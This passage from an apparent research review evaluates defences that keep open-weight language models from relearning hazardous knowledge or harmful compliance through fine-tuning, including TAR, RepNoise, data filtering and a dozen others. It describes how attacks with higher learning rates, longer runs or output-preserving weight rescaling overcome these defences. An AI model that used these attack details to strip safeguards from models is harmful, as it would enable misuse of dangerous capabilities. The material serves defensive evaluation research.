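At the lowest learning rate, TAR appears to block relearning almost completely. Its accuracy rose by less than two points in 510 steps, whereas the unprotected model passed 60% in 93 steps. TAR's protection lasted 126 steps at five times that rate and 66 steps at ten times. RepNoise withstood the whole run at the lowest rate but failed after 40 steps at a higher one. At least seven of the ten methods would have passed a test that used only the lowest rate.

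TAR may have succeeded at that rate partly because the run was short. If the size of each update is proportional to the learning rate, 126 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ correspond to 630 steps at 10⁻⁶, which is more than the test allowed. The same calculation for RepNoise gives only 200 steps, so run length does not explain every case.

The methods did slow relearning somewhat at the higher rates. TAR needed three to seven times as many steps as the unprotected model, and RepNoise 1.3 to 3.3 times. These ratios probably overstate the protection, because the unlearned models started from lower accuracy. They are also imprecise because, judging by the step counts, Rosati and colleagues seem to have measured accuracy only every ten steps.

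Sharpness-aware minimisation made little difference at most learning rates. NPO-SAM lasted 73 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 66 for NPO, and the two were about equal at the next two rates. Fan and colleagues had found a clearer benefit, but their attacks used only 20 to 60 examples.

The results for GradDiff, another unlearning method, show why an average over seeds can mislead. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, GradDiff lasted 223 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 248. These figures are consistent with two runs that succeeded after about 80 steps and one that reached the 510-step limit. An attacker would probably have needed about 80 steps and perhaps a second try.

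### A model that never saw the material

The filtered model in the table comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text related to biological threats before training, rather than using penalties or weight transformations, and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strongest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, or about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of those in the final phase. A more selective version sent such documents to a small classifier. The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

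O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology papers for about 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). The filtered models improved somewhat on questions about biological threats but still scored well below the model trained on unfiltered data. They resisted far more training than models protected with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

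Differences between the tests may partly explain why this result differs from Rosati and colleagues' table, where the filtered model passed 60% after 126 steps at the highest learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers, while Rosati and colleagues trained on questions in the same format as the test. O'Brien and colleagues also found that picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, so they used a set of questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone, and another that tested each answer separately. Some of the rapid gain in Rosati and colleagues' test may therefore have come from learning how to take the test. However, O'Brien and colleagues used only one learning rate, in two runs that trained all the weights and two that used LoRA, so their result could also depend on the learning rate.

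A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information in its prompt. Circuit breaking made this harder, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined such information with fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Filtering therefore does not replace methods that protect refusals.

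### Whether missing information makes relearning slow

Stephen Casper, a co-author of the study, said in a University of Oxford news article that removing the knowledge from the start left the model with "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They measure information as mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) and show that a model can contain no information about a harmful task by this measure and still learn it immediately.

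One of their examples has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx for an input x of either 1 or −1. The correct answer to the harmful task is x, so the harmful loss is ½(ab − 1)². If a = 0, the output is always zero, and the released model contains no information about the answer, whatever the value of b. But b determines whether fine-tuning can recover the answer. If b = 1, one gradient step at a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model answers perfectly. If b = 0, both gradients are zero, and gradient descent never makes any progress.

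Filtering out a set of documents does not remove everything that would help a model learn their contents. A model trained on ordinary biology already has many of the concepts it needs. How fast it learns the rest depends on its gradients, and these can change even when its outputs do not.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on the *Deep Ignorance* models. They rescaled some attention weights without changing the models' outputs, much as SpecDef does with other weights, then trained each model on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, with three seeds.

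| Model | Median steps to 60% accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model had lost no knowledge. When one model relearns more slowly than another, missing information is therefore not necessarily the cause.

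Rosati and colleagues also suggest that filtering may give little or no resistance once rescaling is taken into account. The experiment does not establish this. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, though with three seeds this could be chance. The comparison also speeds up only the filtered model, whereas by the paper's own reasoning a fair test would compare each model in its fastest form. The experiment used 293 steps of plain gradient descent, which is very different from the roughly 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

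The theoretical point holds regardless of these doubts, and it also applies to unlearning. In a single run on a tiny BERT model trained to unlearn a task, a rescaling that preserved the model's outputs cut the number of steps needed to relearn the task from 280 to 25. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can still be useful, but they argue that a guarantee must also limit how much progress an attacker can make at every stage of training, including after any rescaling that takes little compute.

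### Four templates for fifteen defences

Zloczower and colleagues looked for a weakness shared by the fifteen defences they had sorted into anchoring and self-destruction. They found that almost all minimise one of four kinds of loss. In the table, L_align is the alignment loss (which here includes a term for general ability), L_c is the capability loss and L_h is the harmful loss. The fifteenth defence, KT-IPA, appears twice because it combines changes to internal activations with training against simulated attacks.

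| Template | Loss | Methods | What the protection covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable region | max over small δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Changes up to a chosen size |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | RepNoise, KT-IPA | Internal representations at the time of the defence |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA | A short simulated attack |
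| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM, SDD | The link between harmful and harmless behaviour at release |

R_purge is a penalty that removes useful structure from the model's activations on harmful text, and L_couple ties harmful learning to a loss of ability. In the look-ahead template, θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and R specifies the property they should have. The method is an anchoring defence if R rewards refusals at θ′, and a self-destruction defence if R rewards collapse, as in CTRAP.

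The classification is approximate in places. LoX has no training loss and only aims for the same kind of region, while AntiDote trains against generated attacks and could equally count as a look-ahead method. The fifteen methods don't include SpecDef, BECON or the condition-number regulariser.

The templates all rely on a limited set of assumptions about the attacker, which the defender fixes before release. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that a defence would weaken as an attacker kept training, and they tested this with one attack that ran much longer than most.

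### Six defences over 3,375 steps

They applied each of six methods (Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The methods cover every template except information removal. The researchers then trained each protected model, and an unprotected copy of each original, with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on protected models and 12 on unprotected ones. Each run lasted three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps.

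The researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run. For harmfulness, a judge model scored 1,000 answers from 0 to 1 according to how useful they were for the harmful request. For ability, they averaged accuracy on four sets of general questions, 600 in total.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The average increase was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. The smallest increases are weak evidence of failure by themselves, and comparing protected models with unprotected ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three passes through the data: the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished at 0.528.

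Ability changed in very different ways, as four runs at the highest learning rate show.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness | Ability: release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| Qwen3, VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| Zephyr, VAA | Never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is supposed to make a model collapse under harmful training, but Zephyr with CTRAP lost only about seven points of ability while becoming very harmful. VAA, which is not designed to cause collapse, came closer to causing it on Qwen3.

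VAA on Zephyr was the clearest exception to the general pattern, because harmfulness stayed low at every learning rate. However, the protected model scored 42.5% on ability at release, compared with 66.4% for unprotected Zephyr. The judge scores answers by their usefulness, so a less capable model may get a lower harmfulness score even when it complies. The results don't show how much of the protection came from lasting refusals and how much from damage to the model, or whether the protection would survive a longer attack.

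Zloczower and colleagues attribute their results to continued training moving a model out of the region its defence covers. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly, because they tracked harmfulness and ability, not how far the weights had moved. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the unprotected model. Some defences may therefore have given little protection against this attack from the start, leaving little for longer training to erode.

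The study has other limitations. Every run used the same random seed, and the three learning rates can't replace repeated runs because each is a different attack. The attack data was entirely harmful, whereas a method such as Booster has worked best on customer data that is mostly harmless. The researchers also had to adapt sharpness-aware unlearning from removing biological knowledge to preventing harmful answers. They measured ability with the same 600 questions they used to choose settings for four of the defences, so the ability scores are not an independent check on those choices.

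### What a sound test needs

None of these studies tested many methods with several learning rates, several seeds and long runs all at once.

| Study | Methods | Learning rates | Runs per setting | Longest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, TAR tests | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 steps |
| Rosati and colleagues, February 2026 | 10 earlier ones and SpecDef | 5 | 3 | 510 steps |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering and circuit breaking | 1 | 2 with LoRA, 2 without | About 10,000 steps |
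| Zloczower and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3,375 steps |

All four included a model without the defence. This control is essential because a final harmfulness of 0.52 is hard to interpret without knowing that an unprotected model reaches 0.528 under the same training. The control should differ from the protected model only in the defence. For a model trained on filtered data, the control should be the same architecture trained on unfiltered data, not an unrelated model such as Llama.

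Testers also must choose learning rates that suit the protected model, since a defence can change which rates work, as SpecDef does. For an open-weight model, the important result is the attacker's best across all rates and seeds. A provider worried about accidental damage has more reason to look at the average.

A run is long enough only if more training would not change the conclusion. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from research on adversarial examples, which is to double the length of the attack and confirm that it does not succeed more often. Their longest run does not show whether more training would change the result for VAA on Zephyr. The best point for an attacker may also come before the end of the run, as it did for VAA on Qwen3, so measuring only after the last step can miss it.

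Testers need to measure a model's ability whenever they measure its harmfulness, and on more than one kind of task. Otherwise they can mistake a ruined model for a safe one, or overlook damage that the defence did before release. TAR's results on GSM8K show how much testers can miss when they use a single general benchmark.

Testing this widely takes a lot of computing. Zloczower and colleagues ran 324,000 training steps and generated about two million answers to harmful prompts, counting those for some extra unprotected models. Using three seeds would have required nearly a million steps. Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which attack settings a thorough test needs. Researchers also don't agree on whether to measure the resources an attack needs in steps, tokens, computing or human effort. Most tests cover only fine-tuning, although pruning a model's weights, merging it with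 another model or storing it at lower precision can also weaken safeguards.

Developers have no standard procedure for adversarial fine-tuning tests before they release a model, and few publish any results. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before release.
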